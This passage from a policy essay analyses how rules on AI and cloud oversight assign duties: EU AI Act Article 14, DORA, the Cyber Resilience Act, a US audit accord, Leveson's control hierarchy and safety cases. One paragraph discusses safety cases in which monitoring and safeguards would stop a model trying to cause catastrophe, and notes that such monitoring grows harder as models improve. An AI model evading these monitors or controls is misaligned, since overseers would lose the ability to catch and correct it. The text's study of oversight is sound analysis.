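Their interests may explain some of this. A slowdown that preserves companies' relative positions suits a company that is ahead, like Anthropic, better than one trying to catch up, like Meta. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a company will do. Musk signed the 2023 letter in favor of a pause and founded an AI company the same year. Amodei's decision in November to delay Anthropic's next model is better evidence that he meant what he wrote, because the company gave something up by waiting.

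### Do stories about AI change policy?

Many researchers suspect that the way people talk about AI affects how governments regulate it. The evidence so far mostly shows that similar ideas appear in public debate and in policy, not that one caused the other.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a statement by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms that AI already causes. They looked at what future each text describes, whom it values, what role it gives to science and how much choice it leaves people. They conclude that such narratives have the "potential" to enter policy-making and make some options seem unthinkable. This caution is appropriate, because they did not trace any of the texts into a law or interview an official. They also can't tell from one text per group how far the group agrees with it.

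Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach read policy documents on AI from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The governments may have chosen this language because they already wanted to spend money on AI. Onur Bakiner examined 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that companies, campaigners and other groups framed the problems in different ways. The study does not show whether these groups succeeded in influencing the law.

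Watson and colleagues describe two opposed narratives, a "dogmatic" one that expects better technology to solve society's problems and a "sceptical" one that stresses the unacceptable risks of AI. They recommend a pragmatic alternative, which judges each system against what it would replace. For an algorithm that allocates housing aid, that means comparing it with the rules officials use now, which may be cruder or less fair. This is good advice, but their article is a selective review of the literature and doesn't test whether either narrative changes policy. They note that investors and politicians who oppose regulation often promote the optimistic narrative. Opposition to regulation may therefore be as much a cause of that narrative as a result of it.

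Money is also a poor measure of a view's influence. The Cosmos Institute calls pessimism the "intellectual incumbent" in AI philosophy because it counted $883 million of economic activity behind that view over ten years, a figure it later raised to about $1.5 billion. These totals indicate how much pessimism's supporters could spend on research and persuasion, but not whom they persuaded.

To show that a text influenced a decision, a researcher would have to trace an idea from one to the other and rule out other reasons for the decision. The 2023 pause letter is a small example. A few weeks after it appeared, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI law wrote their own letter asking for an international summit on powerful AI. They cited the pause letter and called some of its statements too alarmist, but agreed with its core message that AI needed significant political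 attention. The pause letter had clearly given them a reason to ask for a summit, but they did not ask for a pause, and the leading companies went on training larger models.

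## What oversight has to provide, and whether either view supplies it

Whatever the European Union's reasons for regulating AI, its law had to specify who must do what. Operators can lose control in different ways, and each calls for a different remedy. These differences are a better guide to assigning duties than optimism or pessimism about technology, neither of which settles the question.

### Five problems and their remedies

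For each problem, the table lists a remedy alongside the advice that follows from the simplest forms of the tool view and the autonomous-force view.

| Problem | What oversight has to provide | Tool view's advice | Autonomous-force view's advice | What the tool view misses | What the autonomous-force view misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Independent tests, repeated after updates | Train the users | Keep opaque systems out of essential work | Users can't learn what the makers don't know | Some opaque systems work well enough |
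| Cascading failure | Separated failure zones | Punish whoever made the mistake | Expect accidents and build small | Harmless decisions can combine badly | Large systems prevent some small failures |
| Remote power | A local override | Punish misuse | Keep equipment off the network | The power exists even when nobody misuses it | Remote repair can save lives |
| Dependence on a provider | A right to leave, with notice and usable data | Let customers shop around | Refuse before dependence sets in | Leaving may cost too much | Many customers already depend |
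| Weak supervision | Measured reviewers and a rehearsed fallback | Tell supervisors to pay attention | Expect people to adapt to the machine | The job may be impossible | A better design can make it possible |

A local override has to let people keep equipment running as well as switch it off. If an intruder orders a long defrost of a shop's freezer, the manager can stop the heater by cutting the power, but the food will still thaw. He needs an on-site control that keeps the compressor running regardless of commands from the server.

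Separation can also fail in practice. DFRLab's *Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud*, a report published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a storm in 2012 that cut power to an AWS data centre near Washington. Netflix paid to spread its traffic over several data centres to avoid this kind of failure, but it still went down because the system that should have redirected the traffic had broken in all of them.

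Netflix could hardly have found that weakness by itself. DFRLab argues that when organisations move to the cloud, they lose sight of how the systems they depend on can fail, and that regulators also struggle to see this. It wants governments to make cloud companies disclose their dependencies, since nobody else knows them. Regulators could then ask whether hospitals or power companies could work without the data they keep in the cloud, and how long their back-ups would take to start.

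Companies would have to pay for all of these remedies now, while the losses from a later failure may fall on someone else. Social Europe makes this point about spare networks and offline controls, and it is a good reason not to leave the remedies to those companies.

### Whom each philosophy would regulate

In *Whose agency is it, anyway?*, De Cooman connects three philosophies of technology with three approaches to regulation. An instrumentalist lawmaker sees technology as a neutral tool and regulates users, because they decide what it is for. A hard determinist regulates nobody, believing either that technology will solve every problem or that resistance is useless. A soft determinist thinks that technology and society shape each other, much as in the co-evolution view. This lawmaker regulates designers, because they can build their intentions into a machine, but also expects effects that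 no designer intended.

The scheme is useful, but lawmakers don't have to follow it. A tool theorist can support regulating designers, since they also make decisions. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable can still want rules about its effects, just as a government that can't prevent earthquakes can write a building code.

The law-review article *Beyond Instrumentalism* (Pasquale and Cockfield, 2018) argues that the tool view has dominated internet law in the United States. Instrumentalists tend to treat the spread of a technology as proof that people freely chose it, and pay less attention to what made some choices cheaper and easier than others.

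One of the article's examples is section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from much of the liability for what their users publish. Some libertarians thought users could discipline the services without the law, through public criticism or boycotts. Pasquale and Cockfield reply that these methods have repeatedly failed.

Pasquale and Cockfield also explain that courts can miss a gradual change because they look back at one dispute at a time, an approach that suits the tool view. Google and Facebook won several important copyright, trademark and antitrust cases, and each decision may have been legally correct. But those wins, together with the advantage a network gains as more people join it, gave a few companies enormous power. No court had to decide whether the combined result was acceptable. Pasquale and Cockfield think agencies are better placed to decide this, because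 they make rules for the future and can consider many interests at once.

Pasquale and Cockfield sometimes overstate philosophy's influence in their history. Congress had a practical reason for passing section 230. In 1995 a New York court had treated an online service as a publisher partly because it removed offensive posts, which gave other services a reason to remove nothing. Pasquale and Cockfield also count the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig as an instrumentalist, but his argument that software can regulate behaviour much as law does is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology is neutral.

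Their alternative, which they call substantivist, is milder than Ellul's view. They deny that machines control people, and they want law to protect people from online manipulation.

### Does either view suffice?

Defenders of the tool view have a good reply to the table. Pitt found values in every decision people make about an artefact, so by his argument lawmakers can hold designers, contractors and providers responsible as well as users. In the case of the French refrigeration controllers, the manufacturer, the contractor and the shop could each expect somebody else to install the missing updates. A law that gave one of them the duty, and made sure that party had the money and access to carry it out, would probably have protected many of the shops without requiring any theory of autonomous technology.

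The reply is weaker when everyone has acted sensibly. If 1,000 hospitals choose the email provider with the best record, each reduces its own risk, but they may now all lose email at the same time. A tool theorist can make the health ministry responsible for that shared risk, but only after noticing that the hospitals' choices have a combined effect none of them intended. The tool view helps him assign the duty, but he has to study the system to find out what the duty should be.

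Supporters of the autonomous-force view can reply that refusing a technology is a powerful way to control it. The strict version of the view can't recommend refusal, because it holds that nobody is free to refuse. But Winner thought that people could have built many systems differently, and his argument supports rejecting a system whose requirements a society doesn't want to meet. The EU's AI Act does this by banning certain practices, such as some forms of scoring people by their social behaviour. Dafoe's account of competition adds a second way to control a technology, an agreement that changes the rewards for adopting it.

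Refusal is less useful to a hospital that already relies on an AI system for urgent scans. The hospital needs to know how often to test the system and how many radiologists to keep, and Winner's theory doesn't specify either.

The pace of AI development is a harder case for the tool view than the French controllers were. Even if it is clear which executive approved a release and who must answer for it, every company may still release too early because it expects its rivals to. Making that executive liable helps only if the law also applies to the rivals.

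The claim that neither view suffices therefore holds for their simple forms, but less clearly for their developed ones, because each has adopted part of the other. A tool theorist who considers competition and the combined effects of many choices would agree on most of the table with a follower of Winner who names the people able to refuse. The developed tool view may be enough on its own for a problem such as the missing updates.

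### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act calls an operator a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The simplest tool view would not place this duty on the designer.

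Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether the system is used for its intended purpose or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way. This wording gives some support to De Cooman's argument that the Act partly neglects unintended consequences, because the most troublesome effects may be ones nobody foresaw.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. A hospital's ability to oversee its system therefore depends heavily on which measures the provider thought of before the sale.

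Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected behaviour. For a neural network, this can mean knowing from tests where it fails, since nobody may be able to explain why.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since training people about this bias did not stop them missing problems in the flight experiment.
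- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever methods are available.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
- (e) Interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Clause (e) works for a machine that is harmless when stopped. If software that sorts urgent scans stops, patients waiting for a diagnosis may be at risk even though the software itself is in a safe state. Article 14 doesn't require a fallback for them.

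Paragraph 5 concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. This is sensible, but the rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law treats it as disproportionate, and people can lose their freedom through mistakes there.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This partly answers De Cooman, because the duty can apply to a danger that nobody predicted.

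Neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch more errors than they add. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a workshop paper, predicts that checking compliance with the AI Act will be a major task for developers and deployers. An inspector can easily confirm that a hospital has a trained overseer and a stop button, but would have to test the overseer on cases with known answers to find out whether they would notice a wrong diagnosis.

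These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the delay does not affect the Act's bans or its rules for general-purpose models.

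The Act's emphasis on what overseers can do fits a wider principle of EU law. Ojanen explains in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* that legislation should address the effects or functions of technologies without favouring or discriminating against any one of them, which helps a law stay useful when the technology changes. But a provider can stop a hosted model for everyone and can't do that with an open-weights model, and a rule that treats all AI models alike can leave out this difference.

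### Resilience, security and switching

Three other EU laws deal with problems that Article 14 leaves out. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their continuity plans at least once a year, plan how to exit contracts for important computer services, and consider whether they rely too much on one supplier. If they use their own systems to restore backed-up data, those systems must be separate from the ones that failed.

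DORA also lets European supervisors inspect the technology companies on which the financial sector depends most. In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can penalise a company that withholds information, but they can only recommend changes to how it runs its systems. If it ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. That threat is strong only if the banks' exit plans would let them manage without the service.

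DORA comes closest to providing a right to leave and a rehearsed fallback, but it covers only finance. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, sets more general continuity planning requirements for hospitals and energy companies.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital parts, such as the controller of a cold room. The rules also cover any remote service the product needs to work. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell such products with known exploitable flaws. They must also provide security updates for as long as customers can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. Owners must be able to opt out of automatic updates or postpone them, which gives them some control over what the provider installs.

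The law could prevent future attacks like the French one, but most of its duties don't cover equipment already on the market before that date unless someone modifies it substantially. The old controllers could therefore stay in use without updates. The law also doesn't require a manual switch that would let a shop manager override commands from the server.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice, normally has to complete the move within 30 days, and must let customers take their data with them. From January 2027 it can't charge for switching, though it can charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

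These rules remove only some of the costs of leaving. In the lock-in example, a hospital that had used a provider for six years faced 1.1 million euros in conversion costs and 900,000 euros for retraining and hiring, while the move would save it 1.5 million. Because the law does not reduce retraining costs, switching would pay only if it cut the conversion costs by more than 500,000 euros. The right to switch also limits only the notice that a customer must give, not how suddenly a provider may withdraw a service, so it would not have given Fable 5's users any more time.

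### The proposed cloud law

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to increase computing capacity in the EU and reduce dependence on foreign providers. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, according to Commission figures in Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*.

The proposal sorts cloud services into four levels of assurance. The German trade article *Cloud*, drawing on reporting by netzpolitik.org, gives the main requirements and the share of government data the Commission expects at each level. Level 1, for about 70 per cent of the data, requires storage in European data centres. Level 2, for 20 per cent, also rules out remote shutdown by a state outside the EU. Level 3, for 9 per cent, requires the company to have its seat in the EU, be controlled from there and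 employ staff with European nationality. Level 4, the strictest, is for the remaining 1 per cent or so.

On 11 November, two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report that would go further. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems depend on technology that outsiders own and can turn off, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The draft calls for common EU standards and accredited auditors, so that the term "sovereign cloud" means the same thing in every country.

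techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that the draft would also make private companies in critical sectors, such as energy and transport, assess whether particular activities need level 2 or higher. The draft is not yet Parliament's position, and Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the law. Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

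Level 2 would protect against remote power only when foreign states use it. A European provider could still switch off a customer or install a faulty update. If many hospitals moved to the same certified provider, they would still all lose service at the same time when it failed.

### Audits of AI developers

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers companies that develop advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes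 sure the company fixes any problems.

This goes some way towards independent testing, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

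Illinois has taken up audits in a bill, SB 315. Unlike the accord, a statute can penalise a company that skips an audit. In either case, the audit is of little use if the auditor depends on the company for future work or tests a version that the company replaces a week later.

The EU also relies partly on voluntary commitments, such as the code of practice for general-purpose models, although its AI Act is binding. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) see a tension between oversight by regulators and technology companies' growing role in maintaining the rules.

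| Rule | Independent tests | Separated failure zones | Local override | Right to leave | Measured review and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | No | Stopping, not carrying on | No | Trained overseers only |
| DORA | For financial firms | Partly | No | Through exit plans | Rehearsed fallback |
| Cyber Resilience Act | For some products | No | Over updates only | No | No |
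| Data Act | No | No | No | Yes, for cloud services | No |
| Proposed cloud law | Of sovereignty, not safety | No | Against foreign states only | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 and the accord | Audits of developers | No | No | No | No |

None of these rules fully provides a local override, which would let the operator keep equipment running against the provider's commands, or requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' mistakes. Both gaps concern the operator or reviewer, who would be responsible under the simplest tool view.

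### Control as limits and feedback

Leveson's approach to safety can be used to look for such gaps. She describes an organisation and the society around it as a hierarchy in which each level limits what the level below may do and needs feedback to know whether the limits work. The table applies this to the cold room.

| Level | Limit on the level below | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Law requiring safe equipment | Reports of fires and close calls |
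| Regulator | Standards and inspections | Incident reports and test results |
| Manufacturer and contractor | Temperature range and updates | Which controllers lack a fix |
| Store manager | Instructions to staff and settings | Readings from a separate thermometer |
| Controller | Commands to compressor and heater | Temperature in the room |

Everyone in the hierarchy acts on what they believe is happening below them, and accidents often follow when that belief is wrong. An engineer using the method asks what would happen if each command were not given, were given when it was unsafe, came too early or too late, or lasted too long. The last question covers the French attack, in which an ordinary defrost command ran for hours.

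Leveson and her colleagues used this approach to analyse the water poisoning in the small town of Walkerton, Ontario, in May 2000. Bacteria got into a well, seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The province had stopped testing the town's water in its own laboratories in 1996, and the town turned to private ones. No law required a private laboratory to report bad results to the health authorities. When one found contamination, it told only the town's water utility, whose manager hid the result. The utility's staff had also recorded false chlorine readings for years.

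The hierarchy shows that the province had removed a source of information without replacing it. A simple duty to report would have restored it. Blaming only the manager would mean replacing him and leaving other towns with the same weakness.

People can use this method whatever they think about technology. A tool theorist can read the hierarchy as a list of people with duties. Someone who worries about drift will find that Leveson expects limits to weaken over time, as managers under pressure to save money cut spare staff and checks that seem unnecessary.

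### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators can't run an installation until the regulator accepts their case that they have found and controlled the main dangers.

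A hospital that uses software to sort scans by urgency might claim that no error will make an emergency patient wait more than an hour. It would need evidence about how often the software misses an emergency, how often staff catch the mistake, and how long they take to sort scans by hand if the software stops working. The hospital would also name the software version and the scanners in its case, so it would have to review the case after a major update.

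A safety case can support claims about failures so rare that they would take too many tests to check directly. Suppose a cold room can catch fire only if a software limit and a separate thermostat both fail. If each fails in one emergency out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency out of a million. About 3,000 tests of each part without a failure would support the individual rates, while supporting the combined rate directly would take about three million tests of the whole system.

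The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If one in 100 failures of the software limit has a cause that also disables the thermostat, both will fail about 11 times in a million, and testing the parts separately won't reveal the shared cause.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues apply the idea to advanced AI. A developer could argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. The second depends partly on monitoring, which OpenAI found harder with Astra than with its predecessor.

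A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Leveson has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

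### The power to refuse

Both methods assume that somebody is able and willing to reject a bad argument. The regulator in a carefully drawn hierarchy may still depend on the company for all its information, and a developer may write a careful safety case that nobody has the authority to reject. Competition may also discourage a company from rejecting its own safety case, because it could lose ground to a competitor that never wrote one.

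Events in the United States in 2026 show that the power to stop a release can be separated from the reasons and evidence for using it. The government stopped Fable 5 in June without giving the company details of its concern. Under the September accord, companies are to collect evidence about their safeguards, but no one outside the companies gains the power to stop a release.

The EU has given the Commission some of that power. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. It is uncertain how willing it will be to use these powers against a model that many European companies depend on.

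Legal power may not be enough even in an industry with strict rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand a new system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later.

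It helped that regulators in other countries could keep the aircraft out of their own airspace without waiting for the country that built it to act. Governments can similarly bar the use of a finished AI model at home, but they can't stop a company from training one in another country.
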